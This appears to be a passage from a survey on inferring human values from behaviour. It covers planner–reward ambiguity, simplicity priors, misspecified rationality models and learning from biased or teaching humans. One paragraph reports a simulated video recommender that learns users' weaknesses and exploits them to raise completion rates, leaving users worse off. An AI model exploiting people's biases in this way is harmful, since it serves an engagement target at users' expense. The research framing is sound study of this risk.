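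1. The 40% of patients who would have had this blood pressure anyway add 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to A's average advantage.
2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The system's internal model could have A working for all of them and B for none, or the reverse, so they add anything from −0.6 to 0.6.
3. A's total advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

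If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55 and the observer could be sure of A. In this example, the observer can be sure of the choice only if the record already covers most of the new situation. Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the agent knows that some part of its environment has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour is on record.

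These are worst-case results, because they allow the agent to have any internal model that fits the record, however strange. But people have a lot in common, which may be why Centaur could predict choices about magic carpets after training on spaceships. That success still depends on new situations resembling old ones in the ways that matter, and nothing in the record guarantees that they will. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows when the observer has watched the agent in several environments or knows some of the causal relationships involved. For a machine that assists a person, watching in several environments would mean observing how the person responds to different actions by the machine. A later section discusses machines that add a predictive model like this to a separate model for learning values.

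## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes

In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano asked whether a machine could work out even roughly what a person wants if it had unlimited computing power and a table listing what the person would do after every possible sequence of observations. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the limits on data and computation, and he considered it wide open.

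The table lets the machine do whatever the person would have done. To do better, the machine has to identify which entries are mistakes. A more accurate model of the person's behaviour doesn't help, because even a perfect one reproduces good and bad decisions alike. Asking what evolution optimised the brain for doesn't help either, since the most likely answer is reproductive success. Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that one would work for designing a city or running a company.

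### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the question by describing a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. It has the same role as the rationality model $Q(a \mid U)$, except that its policy gives exactly one action for each situation. A pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

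They then proved that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the given policy whatever reward function it receives. So if someone always chooses cake over fruit, that behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann also constructed three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For the cake eater, they look like this:

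| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and outputs the person's actual policy | 0 | 0 |

The greedy pair's reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so if the person drops the plate, it rewards dropping the plate. The anti-greedy pair reverses both the reward function and the planner. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs predict the same behaviour.

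Suppose the person wants to eat less sugar but gives in every time. All three pairs predict the choice of cake as accurately as the truth does, but they would lead a machine to act very differently. A machine that maximised the first reward function would hand over the cake. With the second, it would try to stop the person from doing anything they normally do, and with the third, it would have no reason to do anything.

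Some ambiguity remains even when the machine knows the planner, but it is milder. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), two reward functions that explain the same noisily rational behaviour in one environment differ only by a "shaping" term, $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For example, a reward function could add points for entering the kitchen and subtract them, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. This changes the score at each step but not the best route. Watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments can resolve this ambiguity, but it can't separate planners from rewards, because a compatible planner-reward pair already matches the person's behaviour in every situation.

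### How costly a wrong guess can be

The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. If a machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy $\pi$ it follows,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

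The right-hand side is half the regret of the worst policy under the worst reward function. In the cake example, the largest possible regret is 2, from serving an item worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A machine that always serves cake could incur that regret. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy has a lower worst case.

The factor of one half comes from comparing each reward function with its negative. If $R$ is the reward function with the largest gap in value between the best and worst policies, the machine's policy falls somewhere in that gap. Its regret under $R$ is its distance from the best policy's value, and its regret under $-R$ is its distance from the worst policy's value, because reversing the rewards swaps best and worst. These distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half of it or more.

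This is a worst-case bound, and a machine with a good prior could do much better on average. One reviewer of the paper complained that the bound was hardly new after Everitt's theorem, and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution (NeurIPS 2018, published reviews).

### Why a simplicity prior does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The simplicity prior from an earlier section does this by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the same measure to whole pairs. Their argument has three steps:

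1. Any compatible pair can generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward function. That takes one short extra instruction, so the policy's program is at most slightly longer than that of the shortest compatible pair.
2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, it only needs to say "score 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0" and "take the action with the highest score".
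3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, whatever that pair is.

A similar argument applies to the true pair $(p, R)$ and its opposite, $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function before using it. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the opposite pair's program needs only two more minus signs. For the person who wants to eat less sugar, the opposite pair describes someone who wants to eat more sugar and is bad at getting it, but whose particular errors lead them to take the cake.

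These results don't prove that a simplicity prior would select the wrong pair. "Slightly longer" means longer by at most some constant, and even a few dozen bits can determine which pair this prior favours. If the reasonable pair (the one that matches human judgements of rationality) were also the shortest, a simplicity prior might select it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer, but they have not proved it.

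Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of information about mistakes. For example, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair implies how large this error is for each person and product. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because the greedy and indifferent pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that every action is a mistake.

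But the policy is also very complex, so the conjecture requires that the policy not already contain the information about mistakes. There is some reason to doubt this, because a complete table of the person's behaviour includes their answers to every question, including "Was that a mistake?", and a short program could look those answers up.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the answers aren't stable. People judge their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A program that looks up people's judgements therefore has to specify whose judgement counts, when, and after which arguments. This requirement makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't show how much longer the program would have to be.

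The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair, and a simplicity prior based on it would give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations such as "take the highest" and "reverse the sign" have short programs, as they do in ordinary languages. However, there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The language also affects the choice between a pair and its opposite. If the minus signs add 10 bits, the prior favours the shorter version by about 1,000 to one, but which version is shorter depends on the notation, and observing behaviour cannot change the odds.

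Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. A measure that also counts running time still favours the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but they could be replaced by a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

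Different theories can also fit the same evidence in physics, but the choice between them need not matter in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute it without also refuting general relativity, but an engineer would get the same answers from either theory. With preferences, the choice matters because the machine acts on the reward function. One commenter describes a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Under one model of error, drinking coffee is the mistake and the machine should help the person cut down. Under another, avoiding heroin is the mistake, since people who try it tend to want more.

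Economists have found a similar ambiguity in data on whole populations. In an example from *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), the same choices fit two descriptions. In one, everyone is rational, but half the people would give up a lot of one good for another and half would give up only a little. In the other, everyone is willing to give up the same moderate amount, but half choose irrationally. A policy that suits the first population may not suit the second.

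### Assumptions that could settle the question

Because compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, only the prior can favour one over another. An assumption that favours some pairs over others is called a normative assumption, because it specifies what counts as a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. One example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. People find this too obvious to mention, and programmers may build similar assumptions into their code without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

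A designer could, for example, treat expressed regret as evidence of error. Suppose the person takes the cake and then says they wish they had chosen the fruit. Speech is also behaviour, and someone who loves cake and enjoys complaining would say the same, so the statement alone does not show which they value more. If the designer also assumes that expressed regret is sincere, fruit must have a higher reward than cake.

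But whether an expression of regret is sincere depends on the context. A guest who says "I really shouldn't have" may be complimenting the host. The designer therefore needs rules for judging sincerity, and those rules could become as complicated as the model of mistakes they were meant to replace.

People do make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, and conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Designers could use this agreement as a source of labels, but people don't always agree. When 50 people judged the doughnut example from an earlier section, they split almost evenly over what the person preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour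 in systematically different ways. Even when people do agree, the assumption they share may be wrong.

How a person reasons might provide evidence that their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he will win. Her action is the same either way, but if Alice were a program, her code would estimate the odds from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. Reading the code would settle which motive she had if we knew what its variables stood for. With a human Alice, we would have to work out what patterns of brain activity stand for, which requires further assumptions.

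Even complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not be enough to identify its values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until someone flips a switch, then presses another. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its behaviour, or it may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it to do so. The switch may also change what it wants. We know the whole algorithm but cannot determine from it which description is correct. Some commenters replied that such a simple device has no preferences. That is a reasonable objection to the example, but it leaves open how complex an agent has to be before the question of what it wants has an answer.

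Another commenter suggested assuming that people learn to choose better with practice. A small child offered a cupcake and a cricket may eat the cricket and cry the first time, but reliably choose the cupcake by the fiftieth. Under this assumption, the later choice is the better guide to what the child wants. Giles and Chan's simulations, described earlier, used a similar idea. The assumption seems sound for food that a child can taste immediately, but it fails for smoking, which also becomes more regular with practice.

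### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how few assumptions a machine needs in practice. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it to imitate simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They simulated six kinds of people: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two who misjudged where their steps would take them, one overconfident and the other underconfident. Each kind had a version with noise and one without.

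The researchers assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way on every grid. They then added one of two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** The researchers gave the machine the true reward functions for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. It learned the planner from these and used it to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.
- **Near-optimality.** The machine received no reward functions. Instead, its planner started as an imitation of an optimal one, and the machine then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

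To score each method, they planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. These are the averages over the six kinds of people:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 |
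| Network, learns without either assumption | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning algorithm, assumes near-optimality | 96 | 48 |

Without either extra assumption, the method inferred useless rewards, as the theorem would lead us to expect, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the person was optimal and the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 62% and 64% for the two methods that inferred useful rewards. Choosing a method by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that inferred useless rewards.

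The near-optimal start made the method more robust, but there is little sign that the method captured the biases. For each simulated person, it did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, with an advantage of at most 2.5 percentage points. Its benefit was that the designer didn't have to know which assumption to make. The method that used known rewards helped more in some cases. For noisy hyperbolic discounters, it earned about 99% of the maximum, while the better fixed assumption earned 75% to 77%.

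The network was also an imprecise planner. When people made no random errors, an exact algorithm that wrongly assumed they were near-optimal beat every version of the network on average. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. However, the exact algorithm did very badly when people chose noisily. All the people were simulated, because the researchers needed to know the true rewards.

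In a later interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that the assumption of planning "in the same way" has no precise definition, because one planner could contain a separate rule for every grid. In practice, the method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. The 3% result shows that this kind of simplicity wasn't enough by itself either.

The known-rewards method needs situations where we already know what people want. Experimenters can create some by assigning goals, as the Minecraft researchers did with houses. Filan mentions another method from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. If people want to win the prize and maximise expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also starts from known rewards. It recovered the attention biases of simulated drivers,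 but left inferring biases and rewards together to future work.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. They proved that with enough data this method approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows, even if the behaviour is far from optimal or consists of gestures. The method came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and also worked on simulated robot tasks. The guarantee applies only if people behave in the same way in training and in use. A network trained on people pursuing assigned goals in a laboratory might therefore infer the wrong rewards for the same people at home, and nobody could check this without knowing what they wanted there.

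Another option is to specify a family of possible errors and fit it together with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models playing three games about sharing resources. Its model allows for discounting, planning only one step ahead, repeating earlier moves and random lapses. The model predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and a version fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

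Better prediction doesn't show that the model separated preferences from errors correctly. In this experiment, the researchers could also compare the inferred preferences with the 24 profiles they had used to tell the language models what to care about. The preferences broadly matched the profiles, with some differences between games and models. This check is imperfect because a language model may not follow its instructions, and no comparable check exists for people whose goals nobody assigned.

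Learning the planner is also risky, because a machine that has learned people's weaknesses can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender designed to get users to finish videos. Users were more likely to finish a video if it matched their preferences or used tricks that worked on them, such as cliffhangers. A system with information about both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that always chose the video they would enjoy most left them better off, although they finished only 46% of the time. The researchers conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of learning biases first. Their simulation assumes that the tricks have no value to users, so it illustrates the risk but does not measure its size in practice.

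## How a wrong rationality model distorts the inferred utility function

Behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their mistakes, so a machine has to assume a rationality model, and no known model describes people exactly. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. A machine can be badly wrong about how noisy people's choices are and still infer the right preferences, but a tiny error about how people discount the future can, in the worst case, make it infer the opposite of what they prefer.

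### The closest wrong answer

A rationality model is misspecified when the true relation between a person's utilities and behaviour is not one the machine considers. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the candidate utility functions with each other.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging, having never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside them. Suppose the larger pack would be worth 2 to the shopper, the flashy pack is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, and the shopper follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. Since they see only the flashy pack, they buy it in 73% of weeks and otherwise go without. The machine uses the same formula and $\beta$, but assumes that the shopper also considered the larger pack. Its two candidate utility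 functions are the true one and one that swaps the values of the packs.

| | Flashy pack | Plain pack | Nothing | Error, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the shopper does | 73% | 0% | 27% | – |
| Forecast if they prefer the plain pack (true) | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1.09 |
| Forecast if they prefer the flashy pack (false) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.36 |

Both forecasts are wrong, but the one from the false utility function is closer. The last column measures the error as

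$$D(U) = \sum_a P^*(a)\,\log\frac{P^*(a)}{Q(a \mid U)}$$

where $P^*(a)$ is how often the person really takes action $a$. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount by which a forecast's average log loss exceeds the noise ceiling. After $n$ independent choices, the logarithm of the odds on $U_1$ over $U_2$ has grown by about $n\,(D(U_2) - D(U_1))$. As happens when the true utility function is missing from the prior, the posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate with the smallest $D$, even if that $D$ is large. A machine that picks the single best-fitting utility function instead of keeping a full posterior ends up with the same answer.

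Each purchase of the flashy pack multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by 2.7, and a week without a peanut purchase leaves the odds unchanged. If the machine starts with even odds, seven purchases in ten weeks raise them to about 1,100 to one, and fifteen in twenty weeks raise them to more than three million to one. If the machine also had data on which packs the shopper had noticed, the same first ten weeks would give odds of about 3 to 1 that the shopper prefers the plain pack.

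### Options the person never had

Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this error. A simulated person showed a robot a path across a 20 × 20 grid with lava on some squares, and the robot tried to infer how much the person minded the lava and each extra step. The person picked the best path from one set of options, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set. For each kind of error, the researchers drew six pairs of sets on each of four grids. They measured regret as the true reward the robot lost by learning with the wrong set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the wrong set helped.

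| The robot's assumed options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because assuming the wrong set of options usually didn't change which path the robot considered best. The average of 2.06 comes from a few cases with very high regret, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it. These cases happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose the person can take only two long routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. If the robot's set contains that route and several shorter ones with less lava, the robot infers that the person prefers lava and long routes.

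The first two figures in the table are equal in size and opposite in sign because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns every loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that such errors cancel on average if both are equally likely and the person would choose the same option from either set.

The options that real people consider are not random, so the researchers also tested a plausible bias. On a fifth grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the regret was 0.67.

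They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the disastrous combination less likely. This rule can still fail, though, as in the peanut example, where the machine went wrong by assuming one option too many.

### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless in general. Let $f$ be the planner that the machine assumes and $g$ the person's real planner. If the person's true reward function is $R_2$, the machine observes the policy $g(R_2)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some $R_1$ for which $f(R_1)$ is that same policy. The planner $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such pair is equivalent:

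$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \equiv R_2$$

The definition also requires that the machine would infer an equivalent reward function if $f$ were correct, and that $f$ could produce every policy that $g$ does. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, two reward functions must have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. These are the errors that each standard planner tolerates:

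| Assumed planner | Errors that keep the best policies | Errors that keep the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any real planner that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

A machine that assumes a person acts optimally interprets every mistake as a preference. Even when the assumption is true, the machine can't recover the person's full ranking of options, because someone who always chooses coffee doesn't reveal whether they prefer tea or water.

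The Boltzmann planner is much more robust to errors about how people choose. If a person takes coffee on 60% of mornings, tea on 30% and water on 10%, the machine infers that coffee is best. This is correct whatever process produced the choices, as long as people take the best option most often, even if they choose carefully in the morning and carelessly at night. For the machine to recover the whole ranking, the person must follow the Boltzmann formula with the same $\beta$ in every situation, but that $\beta$ can differ from the one the machine assumed.

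The smoker, Alice with her deadline, and the person who walks to the closed café all violate the condition that the best action is always the most common one. A person who plans by maximum causal entropy can violate it too, by preferring a junction that leads to many mediocre routes over one that leads to a single good route. The two most popular noisy models are therefore not interchangeable.

None of the three planners is robust, by either standard, to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor or belief would still give a nearly correct reward, but they left this for later work.

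### Errors that only look small

A year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that this expectation fails in the worst case. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are almost unrelated. They proved that if the machine's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no limit on the error below 0.5 holds for every reward function.

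To see why, suppose Ann and Ben can each go straight home, which is worth 1, or take a detour. The detour gives Ann a reward of −900 now and 1,000 one step later. It gives Ben 900 now and −1,000 one step later. Both have a discount factor of 0.90, so the detour is worth 0 to each of them and both go home. Because they behave identically, a machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers the same reward function for both. But at 0.91 the detour is worth 10 to Ann and −10 to Ben, so the detour is better for Ann and going home is better for Ben. The inferred reward function must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. The theorem holds whichever discount factor we use to compare the inferred reward function with the true one.

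A machine's wrong beliefs about the environment cause the same problem. In an example based on theirs, a person crosses a slippery floor, where a step to the right takes them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 per step, so the person behaves the same way under either. If the machine believes the floor has good grip and every step goes straight, the first reward function makes a step to the right worth taking and the second makes it worth avoiding.

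A third theorem covers small errors in the predicted behaviour. Suppose a person prefers coffee to tea by 0.1, so the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ predicts coffee on 52.5% of mornings. The tea is slightly easier to reach, which affects the choice as much as 0.2 of extra reward would, and the person takes coffee on only 47.5% of mornings. The machine infers that they prefer tea by 0.1. An error of five percentage points has reversed the ranking, which is the largest possible error on this scale. Skalse and Abate proved that every planner whose policy changes smoothly with the rewards is this sensitive to small errors, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy planners. Setting a minimum size for the rewards doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel each other almost completely, as Ann's and Ben's do.

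All three theorems describe the worst case, in which a single pair of reward functions is enough to defeat the guarantee. Some of these pairs matter little in practice. The person who gets tea loses only 0.1, but the distance measure ignores the size of the stakes. Other pairs are improbable. Ann's and Ben's rewards are a thousand times larger than the difference they make to behaviour, and a sensible prior might give such rewards very little weight. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding some reward functions could avoid part of the problem, as long as the true one is not excluded.

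### Guarantees under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, although one of their two theorems is as pessimistic as any of Skalse and Abate's results. That theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

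For example, suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the unknown parameter $\theta$ describes which end they like. This person likes the low end but has an odd attraction to a tiny interval next to 1. The machine observes one setting, at 1, and infers that they like the high end. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, with good reason, because the example places the quirk at exactly the actions the machine recorded, and the person would rarely choose a setting in such a narrow interval.

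Their second theorem limits the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\theta^*$ holds the true reward parameters, $\tilde{\theta}$ holds the inferred ones, and $D$ is the divergence defined above, evaluated at the true reward and averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving $D$ halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred parameters.

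The theorem needs two assumptions. First, exactly one set of reward parameters must fit the data best under the person's real planner. This excludes the ambiguity that the previous section described. The second assumption is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. This must hold under both the real planner and the assumed one. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as $\theta$ rises, it must not become more likely again as $\theta$ rises further.

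Simple tasks can break this rule. Suppose one road leads to two shops, worth $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$, and another road leads to a shop worth 6. The first road is better when $\theta$ is below 4, worse when $\theta$ is between 4 and 6, and better again when $\theta$ is above 6. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid.

Even when the assumptions hold, the limit can be loose. In the tea and coffee example, if the machine considers only differences in value between −3 and 3, $c$ is roughly 0.04 and the limit on the squared error is about 50 times $D$. With $D$ at 0.005, this allows a squared error of 0.25, when the real one is 0.04. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that $D$ itself is at most

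$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde{\gamma})(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde{\gamma}-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\tilde{\gamma}$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, this comes to 500, which is far too large to be of any use.

The two lines of work are compatible because they measure different things. If a person prefers coffee by 0.1 and the machine infers that they prefer tea by 0.1, Hong and colleagues count a squared error of 0.04, which is small, while Skalse and Abate count a complete reversal. The first measure is more sensible for pouring this person's drink, but less reassuring if the machine will use the rewards somewhere new. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small errors in the rewards, so they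 don't try to bound how badly the machine might act.

The assumptions also exclude many hard cases. For example, requiring a single best-fitting reward function rules out pairs like Ann's and Ben's. Skalse and Abate object that this requirement isn't met in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues didn't establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations of their work.

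Their experiments support the optimistic view in simple tasks. They used three small grids and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In each task the machine had to infer one number, either the value of a goal or the position of the pad. When the simulated players misjudged the physics, discounted too steeply or were still learning, the error in the inferred number grew gradually with $D$.

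The researchers also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the researchers shifted the machine's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this policy, the machine inferred the pad's position more accurately. But a task with one unknown number allows few of the conflicting pairs of reward functions used in Skalse and Abate's proofs, so these results provide little evidence about richer preferences.

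*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) gives a guarantee for learning from a person who is nearly correct. The machine chooses the environments in which the person demonstrates a task. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the person acts exactly as the rationality model predicts for a slightly wrong reward function, which is the same in every environment. Part of the machine's loss then shrinks with more demonstrations, but the rest is proportional to the person's shortfall from the best behaviour and remains however many demonstrations the person gives.

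Villin and colleagues also analyse the case where $\beta$ is wrong. Their upper bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the relative error in $\beta$, so a 20% error allows four times the shortfall of a 10% error. Skalse and Abate found a wrong $\beta$ harmless because they considered only how policies are ranked. In Villin and colleagues' analysis, the machine acts as noisily as it believes the person does, so its score depends on getting the amount of noise right.

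Under this guarantee, a machine with enough demonstrations does as well as the person, up to a constant factor. It isn't guaranteed to do better, even though outperforming the person was one reason for inferring utilities.

### People who teach and people who just act

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently to teach it. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether walking on the grass is acceptable by watching someone cross a park. If it is acceptable, a person who is simply crossing takes the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a person who is teaching the robot always takes the grass to show that it is acceptable. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

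The robot starts with even odds that the grass is acceptable, then sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes that they are just crossing, the probability that the grass is acceptable falls to one third. If it assumes that they are teaching, the probability falls to zero. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching will therefore become certain that the grass is unacceptable half the time when it is in fact acceptable. The opposite mistake only makes the robot's conclusion too weak.

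Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this asymmetry holds in every game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$. Let $H_0$ be a person who just acts and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to that person. Let $H_1$ be a person who teaches $R_0$ and $R_1$ the robot that responds best to the teacher. Then

$$U(H_1, R_1) \;\geq\; U(H_1, R_0) \;\geq\; U(H_0, R_0) \;\geq\; U(H_0, R_1)$$

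The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a person would only teach $R_0$ if that worked at least as well as just acting. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes they aren't.

They then tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants crossed grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points that a learner would score after watching them. Robots of both kinds then inferred the reward function from each person's moves.

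As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with people who were just acting than the robot that assumed no teaching did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, it guessed slightly less accurately than the other robot, though this difference was not significant. It used a leading model of teaching from cognitive science, with settings that earlier researchers had chosen to fit the same data.

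Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the robot with the more demanding assumption. But letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also found that a model that predicted people's moves better could infer the reward less accurately. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that their best predictor of behaviour inferred useless rewards.

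### Learning from biased people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some irrational simulated people are easier for a machine to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They generated 20 small decision problems at random, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. Each simulated person had one of eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, at various strengths. The machine watched up to 30 actions, applied Bayes' rule exactly, and scored better the more probability it gave to the true reward function.

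When the machine knew the person's exact bias, it learned more from a biased person than from a rational one for seven of the eight kinds of bias, in each case at one or more strengths of the bias. The exception was a model of loss aversion. The machine learned most from optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of irrationality, because it uses the best strength of each kind of bias, and many of the other strengths made inference worse.

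Bias can help because it can make people with different preferences behave differently. In one of Chan and colleagues' driving examples, a driver who plans well takes the same path whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they care about speed, and otherwise merges and stays in lane, so the machine can tell which preference they have. Noise can help too, because a person's less preferred choices carry information, as with the viewer who sometimes watched comedies.

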